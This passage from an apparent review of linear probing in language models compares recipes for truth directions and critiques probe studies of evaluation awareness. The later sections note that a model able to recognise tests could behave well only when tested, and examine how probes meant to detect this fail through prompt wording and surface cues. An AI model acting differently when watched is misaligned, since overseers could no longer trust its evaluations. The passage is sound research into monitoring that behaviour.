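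Removing one group of features at a time can understate what each group contributes, because when two groups carry the same information, the regression can still get it from one after the other is removed. Shen and colleagues also removed groups together, which helps to reveal such overlaps. The ranking still depends on how the researchers describe each property. When they replaced the probabilities of all the possible speech sounds with only the most likely sound, the phonetic features explained less of the same activations. The regression is also linear, so it can miss a feature that affects the activations nonlinearly. Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking groups of features that differ in size and richness, a problem that doesn't arise with two binary properties on a plane but does with almost any real list of features.

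## Why different recipes give different directions for one concept

For a yes-or-no concept, encoding and decoding probes usually give vectors that point in different directions. An encoding probe predicts the activations from a label, such as 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Its regression coefficients are the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones. A decoding probe predicts the label from the activations. Papers have called both of these vectors, and vectors from other recipes, "the truth direction". Researchers use such vectors to detect a concept, push a model towards it or erase it, and a vector that is good for one of these purposes can be poor for another.

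### Four recipes

The difference in means is $d=\mu_+-\mu_-$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean activations of the positive and negative examples. Computing it requires no optimisation, so the same examples always give the same vector. For logistic regression, the direction is the probe's weight vector $w$.

The other two recipes use pairs of inputs instead of labels. A typical pair is a question followed by "yes" and the same question followed by "no". One of the two answers must be true, but nobody tells the algorithm which. Let $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ be the activations for the "yes" and "no" versions of question $i$, after subtracting each group's average to remove whatever distinguishes the two words. The first principal component of the paired differences is the direction along which those differences spread out most:

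$$v=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\sum_i\big(v\cdot(x_i^+-x_i^-)\big)^2$$

If the model represents truth, the differences point one way when "yes" is true and the opposite way when "no" is true, so they spread out along the truth direction. The order within each pair matters because, if the true answer always comes first, subtracting the average difference subtracts $d$ itself.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced, fits a probe $p(x)=\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$ to the pairs. In the version that Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, study, the probe minimises the average over all pairs of

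$$\big[p(x^+)+p(x^-)-1\big]^2+\min\big\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-),\,1-p(x^+),\,1-p(x^-)\big\}^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is small when the probabilities of the two contradictory answers add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would make this loss zero, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises such probes. Replacing $\theta$ with $-\theta$ doesn't change the total loss, so CCS can't determine which end of its direction means "true".

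### Why the first two recipes disagree

Suppose that the activations for each class form a bell-shaped cloud, that both clouds have the same covariance matrix $S$, and that the classes are equally common. The log-odds that an activation $h$ belongs to the positive class are

$$\tfrac12(h-\mu_-)^\top S^{-1}(h-\mu_-)-\tfrac12(h-\mu_+)^\top S^{-1}(h-\mu_+)=d^\top S^{-1}\Big(h-\frac{\mu_++\mu_-}{2}\Big)$$

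The squared terms in $h$ cancel because the clouds have the same shape. This leaves a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, which is the form that logistic regression fits. With enough data, the fitted weights therefore point along $S^{-1}d$. This direction is parallel to $d$ only if $d$ is a principal component of $S$.

For example, take two neurons that each have a variance of 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.9. The concept raises the first neuron's average by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged, so $d=(1,0)$. The logistic regression direction is

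$$S^{-1}d=\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The angle between the two vectors is 42 degrees. The second neuron carries no information about the concept by itself, but logistic regression gives it nearly as much weight as the first because the two neurons share most of their noise. Subtracting 0.9 times the second neuron from the first cuts the variance from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the gap between the classes at 1. The logistic regression direction therefore separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the difference in means.

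The difference in means is better for moving examples from one class to the other. Adding $d$ to every negative example makes their distribution exactly match that of the positive examples. No multiple of $(1,-0.9)$ does this, because it also lowers the second neuron, which the concept doesn't affect. Both vectors are correct, but $(1,-0.9)$ gives the weighted sum that best separates the classes, while $d$ gives the average difference between them.

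Logistic regression can also give different directions, depending on its penalty for large weights. The effect is easiest to calculate for ridge regression, whose direction is $(S+\lambda I)^{-1}d$. In the example, this direction is 42 degrees from $d$ without a penalty and 24 degrees from it when $\lambda=1$, and it approaches $d$ as the penalty grows. The penalty matters most when there are fewer examples than dimensions, as in the truth experiments on Llama.

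### From a classifier's weights to the concept's pattern

In 2014 Haufe and colleagues gave a formula for converting a decoder's weights into the pattern that the decoded property leaves in the data. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, apply it to image networks. If $z=w\cdot h$ is the decoder's output, the pattern is

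$$\hat s=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(h,z)}{\operatorname{var}(z)}$$

The numerator is $w$ multiplied by the covariance matrix of the activations. For the two neurons, multiplying $(1,-0.9)$ by $S$ gives $(0.19,0)$, which has no weight on the second neuron and points in the same direction as $d$. Multiplying by the covariance of the two classes pooled together gives the same direction.

The formula assumes a simple model of the data, which Doumanoglou and colleagues write as $h=\alpha s+\beta q$. Here $h$ is an activation, $s$ is the concept's direction, $\alpha$ is how strongly the concept is present, and $q$ is a "distractor" that varies for other reasons. To recover $\alpha$ exactly, a decoder with weights $w$ must satisfy $w\cdot s=1$ and $w\cdot q=0$, so its direction depends on the distractor as well as the concept. If a new dataset has a different distractor, the best decoder changes even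 though the network still represents the concept along $s$. So a difference between two probes' weights is weak evidence that a network represents a concept differently in two settings.

The correction has a limit. If the distractor tends to accompany the concept in the dataset, the best that the formula can return is

$$s+q\,\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\alpha,\beta)}{\operatorname{var}(\alpha)}$$

so the distractor remains in the recovered pattern. The difference in means has the same problem. Converting the weights undoes noise cancellation, but only different data can separate two properties that occur together.

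Researchers use the two kinds of vector for different tasks. Doumanoglou and colleagues use the decoding direction to mark where a concept such as "sky" appears in an image, and the encoding direction to test how the network's prediction changes when the concept becomes stronger. Marks and Tegmark use $d$ for interventions and for testing a mean-based probe on new datasets. They use $S^{-1}d$ when they test the probe on more statements from its own dataset, where they can expect the same noise.

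The choice of direction also matters for erasing a concept. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which implies that no linear probe can beat a constant guess once two classes have the same mean. Projecting out $d$ makes the means equal. In the two-neuron example, a linear probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.63 if we project out the logistic regression direction instead.

### Truth directions: the recipe or the data?

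Marks and Tegmark found a large gap between the effects of the two recipes' interventions on the 13-billion-parameter model. The gap was much smaller on the 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows the effects of pushing Spanish–English statements from "FALSE" to "TRUE" and from "TRUE" to "FALSE", on the scale where 1 is a complete switch.

| Training statements | Recipe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
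|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
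| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |

Part of the gap in the smaller model may come from the length of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that, according to its own probe, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. For the difference in means, the vector they add is $d$. For any other weights $w$, it is

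$$\frac{w\cdot d}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,\qquad\text{with length}\quad \lVert d\rVert\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $w$ and $d$. Logistic regression therefore always gets the shorter push. If the rest of the model responded in proportion to movement along $d$, the effect would shrink by a factor of $\cos^2\varphi$, and an angle of 66 degrees would be enough to turn 0.77 into 0.13. The experiment shows that the logistic regression vector has less effect at the length its probe recommends, but not how it would compare with $d$ at equal length.

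The training data mattered as much as the recipe. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.71 on the intervention when it came from "larger than" statements alone and 0.26 when "smaller than" statements were added. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising, because probes trained on the larger, more diverse dataset were more accurate at classifying the Spanish–English statements.

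In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that the model matters more than the recipe. They compared four recipes: difference in means, logistic regression, a support vector machine (which finds the boundary with the widest margin) and a multi-layer perceptron. They trained the probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The differences between recipes were negligible from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards.

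Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. Their result also concerns only classification. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many different directions can classify the same statements about equally well, as Marks and Tegmark's two directions for the cities dataset did, so equal scores don't imply that two recipes found the same direction. The experiment does support the narrower claim that changing the recipe would not have fixed the probes that failed on negation.

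### The direction that reverses under negation

Bürger and colleagues' account of those failures can be written as a simple model. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for a plain statement and $-1$ for one containing "not". Leaving out topic and other influences,

$$h=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

where $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ is the one that reverses under negation. The product $\tau p$ has a simple meaning: it is $+1$ when the claim would be true without the "not". "Paris is not in Australia" is true, so $\tau=+1$, but "Paris is in Australia" is false, so $\tau p=-1$. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model might have such a feature because it tracks how closely two things are associated, such as "Beijing" and "China".

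On this model, the difference in means is $2(t_G+t_P)$ for plain statements and $2(t_G-t_P)$ for negated ones. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the cosine between these two vectors is

$$\frac{\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2}{\lVert t_G\rVert^2+\lVert t_P\rVert^2}$$

The same recipe therefore gives nearly opposite directions when $t_P$ dominates, perpendicular ones when the two are equally strong, and nearly the same direction when $t_G$ dominates. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the plain and negated city statements separated in opposite directions in early layers, along perpendicular directions by layer 12, and along aligned directions in later layers. The shares of variance that Poulis and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fit the same pattern. If the shares are proportional to the squared lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$, the cosine between the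 two directions is about −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12.

This disagreement appears even when the recipe stays the same, so it comes from the data and the layer. A training set with equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves a difference in means of $2t_G$. Adding the negated statements improved the cities directions in every 13-billion-parameter column of the table. Poulis and colleagues argue that Bürger and colleagues' two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage of the computation, not a universal property of truth in language models. The two directions exist at layer 12, but their relative strength there is weak evidence of their relative strength at other layers.

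The choice of layer may also have affected Bao and colleagues' results. They picked the layer where the variance between true and false statements was highest relative to the variance within each group, but the direction at that layer may not be the one that carries over best to other kinds of statements. For Llama-3.1-8B they picked layer 12, where the explanatory model above predicts that a direction from plain statements will do poorly on negated ones.

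### A truth direction without labels

In every labelled recipe, people's labels may differ from how the model classifies the same examples. CCS avoids this problem because it uses no labels. But its loss doesn't refer to truth, so any property that flips between the two members of each pair can satisfy both terms of the loss. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues proved that CCS can find features other than truth and demonstrated this in experiments. Levinstein and Herrmann also reported settings in which CCS failed to find truth.

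Schouten and Bloem tested the method's two loss terms separately, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7B and 30 random starting points per dataset. With only the confidence loss, average accuracy was 98% on city statements and 94% on Amazon reviews, close to the full method's 99% and 93%. With only the consistency loss, it fell to 70% and 67%. The consistency loss was supposed to be the main part of the method, and the confidence loss was supposed to prevent the trivial answer of 0.5. But the consistency loss alone still did badly when they prevented that answer in other ways.

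The confidence loss pulls $\theta$ towards the top principal components, because a probe can give confident answers only along a direction where the activations vary. On film reviews, probes trained with this term alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first component. CCS therefore works partly because truth is often among the most prominent differences in a dataset that researchers built to vary in truth.

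To remove the preference for high variance, Schouten and Bloem compare the variance of the sums $x_i^++x_i^-$ along each direction with the variance of the original activations. A property that flips within pairs cancels in the sums, while everything that the pairs share adds up. If they subtract one variance from the other, the problem reduces to

$$v=\arg\min_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\sum_i (v\cdot x_i^+)(v\cdot x_i^-)$$

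This is the direction along which the two members of each pair lie furthest on opposite sides of zero. It is the solution of an eigenvalue problem, so finding it doesn't require a random starting point. Using the differences $x_i^+-x_i^-$ instead of the sums gives the same direction.

The new method matched CCS on the datasets where CCS was reliable. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS scored from 49% to 90% depending on its starting point, and the new method scored 82%. The new method also did much better than the first principal component of the differences on some datasets. When Schouten and Bloem took activations from the final full stop of the city statements, the first component scored 51% and their method scored 99%. The second component scored 97%, so truth was a source of variation in the differences, but not the largest one.

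They had hoped to find one method for the best classifier and another for the direction that turns one member of a pair into the other, but acknowledge that they did not. The two-neuron example shows which of the two each recipe returns. The table gives each recipe's angle from $d$, where negative angles are on the same side of $d$ as logistic regression. The members of a perfectly matched pair differ only in the concept, while those of an unmatched pair also have independent noise.

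| Recipe | Unmatched pairs | Perfectly matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0° | 0° |
| Logistic regression | −42° | −42° |
| First principal component of the differences | 37° | 0° |
| Contrastive eigenproblem | 0° | −41° |

With better pairs, the principal component becomes $d$ and the eigenproblem's solution becomes almost the same as the classifier's direction. Real pairs fall somewhere in between, so both their quality and the wording of the prompts that form them affect what a label-free recipe measures.

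The eigenproblem also returns a ranked list of further directions, which can reveal a fault in the data. On COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, CCS never scored above 68%. Schouten and Bloem examined the examples with the most extreme values along the top direction, which seemed to track whether an answer was pleasant or unpleasant. One question offered "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him" as reactions to someone cutting in line. This interpretation rests only on selected examples, but it fits the objection that CCS finds any feature that takes opposite values within the pairs. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. Across the datasets, CCS was least reliable where no single direction stood out in this ranking.

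On statements that place a city in the right or wrong country, each with and without "not", the method found one direction for the truth of the statement, one for the truth of the claim without "not", and one for negation. Schouten and Bloem present this as a replication of Bürger and colleagues, and the first two directions correspond to $t_G$ and $t_P$. They also describe the three directions as orthogonal, but this form of the eigenproblem always returns orthogonal directions, even if the model's own directions for truth and negation are not orthogonal.

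### Tasks and contexts

Poulis and colleagues kept the recipe fixed and made the statements harder. Truth directions appeared in early to middle layers for simple facts about cities, and much later for arithmetic and counting. Even within a single layer, a direction found on one set of statements might not work on another. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities were in a country scored an AUROC of 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so their truth was linearly decodable even though the first probe failed to detect it.

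How well a probe transfers doesn't depend only on how similar the subjects are. A probe trained on single-step equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on facts about cities at that layer, but a probe trained on two-step equations scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. One possible reason is that the model hadn't solved the harder equations. In Poulis and colleagues' plots, true and false statements of this kind are thoroughly mixed. A poor transfer score can mean that the new task has a different direction or that it has no good direction, and distinguishing the two requires training a probe on the new task.

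In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how far truth vectors turn when the model reads a relevant passage. They told four models to support or refute statements, with and without the passage. For each statement they subtracted the activation for the false response from that for the true one, then measured the angle between the vectors from the two conditions. The vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and pointed in much more similar directions in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In later layers the angle levelled off or grew again. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. The passage also usually lengthened the vectors.

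These angles, however, show how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a claim, and they don't isolate truth. The vector is "support" minus "refute" for a true statement and the reverse for a false one. Swapping a statement's label reverses both vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged, so random labels would have given the same results. Adarsh and colleagues separately report that steering along the vectors flips the model's output, but this too could be an effect on whether the model supports or refutes.

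The recipe also inflates the angles because each vector comes from a single pair of activations, without the averaging that reduces noise in a difference in means. If two vectors share an identical component, and each also contains unrelated noise as long as that component, they will be about 60 degrees apart. Noise alone could therefore explain why the angle never reaches zero, which Adarsh and colleagues take as a sign that models keep distinct representations with and without context.

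### Would a second fit give the same direction?

The same recipe can also give different directions for the same concept when the random seed changes. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising two internal states, each with 512 numbers per cell. With each of five random seeds, they trained linear probes to predict whether a digit in a Sudoku grid broke the row, column or box rule. At the last step, probes on the higher-level state were 88% accurate, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But probes for the same target had an average cosine of about 0.71 across seeds, or an angle of about 45 degrees.

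Directions for different targets were more similar than directions from different seeds. The directions for the three rules had an average cosine of about 0.95 with one another. Rodrigues and Kang suggest that the three probes decode a single direction for broken rules. The similarity may also arise partly because probes trained with the same seed share the same sample of cells, and therefore some of the same errors.

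If the probes' errors are independent across seeds, a cosine of 0.71 between two probes means that each has a cosine of about 0.84 with the component they share. The average of five such directions would have a cosine of about 0.96 with that component. Averaging can't remove an error common to all the probes, such as one caused by a confound in the puzzles.

On mazes, stability varied much more. In the higher-level state at the last step, the results included these:

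| Property of the maze cell | Probe accuracy (%) | Cosine across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 100.0 | 0.79 |
| On the shortest path | 98.6 | 0.77 |
| Passable but off the path | 98.5 | 0.47 |
| Corner | 81.0 | 0.19 |
| Close to the goal | 84.9 | 0.06 |
| Dead end | 83.5 | 0.02 |

The average absolute cosine between random directions in this space is 0.035, so the dead-end probes were about as unlike one another as random vectors. Some of this may be due to how these probes were fitted, since dead-end probes reached 96.6% accuracy elsewhere in the same paper. In the lower-level state, the cosine was 0.81 for corners but still only 0.22 for dead ends.

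Accuracy can stay the same while the direction changes because some changes to a probe's weights have almost no effect on its output. In the two-neuron example, the sum of the neurons has 19 times the variance of their difference. The data therefore only weakly constrain the weight on the difference, and logistic regression's errors are largest there. The difference in means instead has its largest errors along the directions of greatest variance. A cosine across seeds also weights every direction equally, so two probes with a low cosine may still give nearly the same scores. The instability may be harmless for detecting dead ends, but a researcher who adds or removes one of these vectors would change a different part of the network's state with every seed.

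## How prompts, inputs and unreported choices change the result

Rewording the prompts used to find a direction can change it systematically, even with the same recipe, model and test set. A new random seed, which leaves the recipe and task unchanged, produces only chance differences. The best evidence for the effect of wording comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave well only when tested, so researchers have looked for signs of the ability in model activations.

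### Do larger models recognise tests better?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They built a difference-in-means direction at each layer from 203 contrasting prompts, such as a question asking whether the model knows it is undergoing an evaluation, with "Yes" and "No" as the possible answers. They then projected 400 other prompts, labelled "testing" or "deployment", onto each direction. A model's score is

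$$\max_{\ell}\,\big|\mathrm{AUROC}_\ell-0.5\big|$$

which takes the best layer and ignores which end of the direction means "testing". The score rose with model size, and they concluded that evaluation awareness follows a power law.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied nearly the same method to 11 models and found no such law. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and was 0.730 at 32 billion.

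Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested whether prompt wording could produce such differences. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as part of an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired each evaluation framing with each ordinary-use framing, which gave 36 pairs and one direction per pair. The task text was byte-for-byte identical throughout, so only the framings could make the directions differ. Noël scored all the directions on the same 400 prompts that the earlier studies used.

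The table shows three of the pairs on four Qwen2.5 models. In all three, the evaluation framing describes a trial that an oversight team is monitoring.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
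| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

That range is less striking than it looks, because each correlation rests on only four points. If the scores were normally distributed noise unrelated to size, every correlation from −1 to 1 would be equally likely, and the lowest and highest of 36 independent correlations would average about −0.95 and +0.95. Noël has stronger evidence from splitting the test prompts in half and fitting each pair's trend separately in each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to about 0.874 for the full set of prompts. The wording therefore has a repeatable effect on the trend across these four models. But both halves use the same models,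 so the test doesn't show that a given framing would produce the same trend in other models.

Noël repeated the design on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, a family from a different developer. The correlations between score and model size again took both signs, ranging from −0.622 to +0.999 on Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 on OLMo-2. Most were positive (67% on Qwen3 and 83% on OLMo-2), but a researcher who picked one pair at random would still find that the score falls with size about a third of the time on Qwen3 and a sixth of the time on OLMo-2.

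The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions built from the same pair of framings, using separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. The 0.9995 is so high partly because each task appears in both framings, so most of what is specific to the task cancels in the subtraction. The 0.375 average includes directions that share one of their two framings. Noël estimates that 27.3% of the variance in the directions is common to all of them, which implies a cosine of about 0.27 between directions that share neither framing.

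Two directions with a low cosine between them can still have similar effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 between steering vectors built from the same data with different prompt templates. Yet the vectors from each template steered the models about equally well on average, and a behaviour that was hard to steer with one template tended to be hard to steer with the others. In Noël's experiment, by contrast, the scores changed along with the directions.

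### How much of the score belongs to the model?

Educational testing addresses this problem with generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Suppose that several examiners mark every student's essays on several topics. The marks vary because the students differ in ability, but also because some topics are harder and some examiners stricter. The theory calls the topics and examiners facets of the measurement and estimates how much of the variance each contributes. The estimates are cleanest in a fully crossed design, where every combination of student, topic and examiner occurs. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, uses a fully crossed design with 300 people, 2 tasks, 6 text encoders and 4 scoring methods, which gives 14,400 scores.

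In Noël's analysis, models take the place of students, and the framings and test prompts are facets. Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models account for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Comparisons between models become unreliable when there is a large interaction, which is the part of the variance that arises because a framing raises some models' scores and lowers others'. A framing that raised every model's score by the same amount would not affect the comparison. When such an interaction dominates, according to *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), a score can't be credited to the model alone, because it holds only for that model tested with that particular instrument. The order of Noël's four models varied so much between framings that Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was only 0.066.

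The reliability of a comparison between models is

$$E\rho^2(k,n)=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k}+\dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n}+\dfrac{\sigma_{res}^2}{kn}}$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{mw}^2$ the interaction between model and framing, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ the interaction between model and test prompts, and $\sigma_{res}^2$ the remainder. The study averages over $k$ framing pairs and $n$ blocks of test prompts. A reliability of 1 means that new framings and new test prompts would reproduce the differences between the models exactly.

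With one framing pair and one block, reliability is 0.018. Adding test prompts shrinks the last two terms in the denominator but not $\sigma_{mw}^2$, so even an unlimited number would raise reliability only to 0.021. Adding framings does shrink the $\sigma_{mw}^2$ term. Noël's figures imply that $\sigma_{mw}^2$ is about 47 times $\sigma_m^2$, while $\sigma_{mi}^2$ is about 3.5 times $\sigma_m^2$. With unlimited framings, reliability would reach about 0.22 with one block of test prompts and, by Noël's estimate, 0.541 with the number of blocks in the design. More test prompts are therefore useful only once a study has many framings.

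Researchers often ask for a reliability of 0.80. These four models can't reach that with any number of framings unless the test set also grows. Noël estimates that about nine pairs would be enough if the models really differed as much as Manek's published scores suggest. An analysis that treats the two kinds of framing as separate facets requires 56 evaluation framings. For the OLMo-2 models, the simpler formula gives ten pairs, based on the differences Noël measured between them.

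These numbers are rough. Noël's paper is a single-author preprint, and its main variance estimates rest on four models from one family. The model's share of the variance was 3.2% on Qwen3 and 13.1% on OLMo-2, so 0.8% is not a general figure for probes. The share also depends on how different the models are. When Noël added a family of very small models, one estimate of reliability across families rose from 0.00002 to 0.640, and Noël rejected the higher figure because it mostly reflected the new models' size. Such estimates can also be imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to five models' scores on safety benchmarks and estimated reliability at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Still, in Noël's data, the interaction between model and framing was larger than the variance between models in all three families that had the full design.

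### Choices that papers leave out

To reproduce the earlier studies' scores, Noël had to guess several details that the papers don't state, including which layers count towards the maximum, whether blank tokens enter the average, whether long prompts are cut off and how the prompt file marks the end of a line. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure, all consistent with the published descriptions, and added them to the analysis as another facet. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component, though this percentage depends on which versions Noël chose to write. Even line endings mattered. In one case, a spreadsheet file changed them, the model split the prompts into tokens differently, and one of Noël's main results changed sign.

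Chaudhary and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they ran one model, GPT-OSS-20B, with three chat templates, the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's. The default template gave a substantially higher score than the other two. They think this is probably because the model's developers had optimised the default template. Chaudhary and colleagues used developers' templates throughout, which is sensible, but these templates add different text to the prompts, so they can still affect comparisons between model families.

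### What a meaningless direction scores

To find out what the same procedure would produce from a direction with no meaning, Noël adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task to difference-in-means directions. In Manek's published data, each pair consists of a question with the answer that signals an evaluation ($a_i$) and the same question with the other answer ($b_i$). Noël multiplies each difference by a random sign before averaging:

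$$d(s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,(a_i-b_i),\qquad s_i\in\{-1,+1\}$$

A direction computed from randomly shuffled labels uses the same prompts and the same search for the best layer, but nothing consistently distinguishes its positive end from its negative one. The average score of 200 such directions is the permuted-label floor.

Noël calculated floors for four of Manek's models. Manek's published code formats the prompts in two ways and doesn't record which one produced the results, so Noël used both. The floors were between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was below both floors, 0.203 and 0.220. One model's score was two standard deviations above its floor with the first format, two other models' scores were with the second, and no model's score was with both. A published score of 0.2 is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems, though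 these results don't prove that the directions are empty.

Searching for the best layer explains only a little of this. With 200 prompts in each class, scores unrelated to the labels would usually give an AUROC within 0.06 of 0.5, and the best of 30 layers would rarely be more than 0.1 away. A better explanation is that the test set is too easy to separate. Its "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and its "deployment" prompts are real requests from users. A classifier that Noël trained on word counts alone separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Words like "choice" indicated testing, and words like "write" and "message" indicated deployment. Since the classes differ in many ways, even an arbitrary direction is likely to pick up some of the difference.

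The word-count classifier was trained on the test set's labels, unlike the probes, so its score of 0.993 can't be compared directly with theirs. It still shows that a probe could do well on this test without detecting anything about evaluation. The standard test set for refusal directions has the same weakness, since a word-count classifier also scores 0.993 on it.

### Which published claims survived?

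The scaling result of Chaudhary and colleagues still holds in Noël's reanalysis. After Noël subtracted what the search for the best layer would yield by chance, the correlation between score and model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. But Noël did not do the stronger check, a permuted-label floor, which would have required running 15 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the data released with one of the two earlier studies, two files also appear to have their rows and columns swapped. This problem is unresolved, and the sign of that study's trend depends on which orientation is correct.

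The choice of models is a more likely cause of the disagreement between the two studies than wording, which is Noël's explanation. The experiment shows that wording could reverse a trend, but it probably didn't here, because both studies appear to have used the same 203 prompts, which Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of their main analysis because of anomalous results, which they linked to reports that these models had seen benchmark data in training. In their appendix, Qwen scores don't rise with size, just as Manek found. In both studies, the best layer in Qwen2.5-32B is the second of its 64 layers.

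Manek's main claim was that the best layer in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 is near the end of small models and much earlier in large ones. Noël considers the claim unproven because the AUROC is nearly flat around its peak. Resampling the test prompts moved the best layer across 26% of the network in a typical model and 83% in the worst case, so the depth reported for any one model is unreliable. Still, the shift in Qwen, from 97% of the way through the network to 2%, is larger than the typical variation from resampling.

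Manek's method gives another reason to doubt the interpretation that larger models may encode evaluation earlier and as an abstract property of the whole prompt. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is the first layer. Manek describes recording activations as they enter a layer. At the first layer, these are just the vectors for individual tokens, before the model has processed any context. A prompt's score is an average over its tokens, so there it amounts to a weighted word count. That fits Noël's finding about the test set, and it can't reflect an understanding of the prompt.

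### Surface cues in other probes

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested how prompt format affects a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. When another model rewrote the user requests as multiple-choice questions and structured word problems, the probe labelled 94.5% of them "evaluation". Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

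A second probe, trained on a mixture in which format no longer revealed the label, mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. Devbunova concludes that this probe learned the underlying concept. However, all the conversational "evaluation" prompts in the mixture came from a single dataset of dialogues, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources instead. It also labelled every prompt from two safety benchmarks "deployment", even though these prompts exist to test models.

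Newer studies still rely on small sets of prompts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built directions from 16 pairs of prompts that contrast talking to a real user with talking to an AI evaluator. In each of six models, the direction at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, and random directions did worse. But the test compared real chat logs with prompts from an honesty benchmark. The random-direction control shows only that the direction separates these two sources better than an arbitrary one does. A direction could do that even if the model had no representation of being evaluated.

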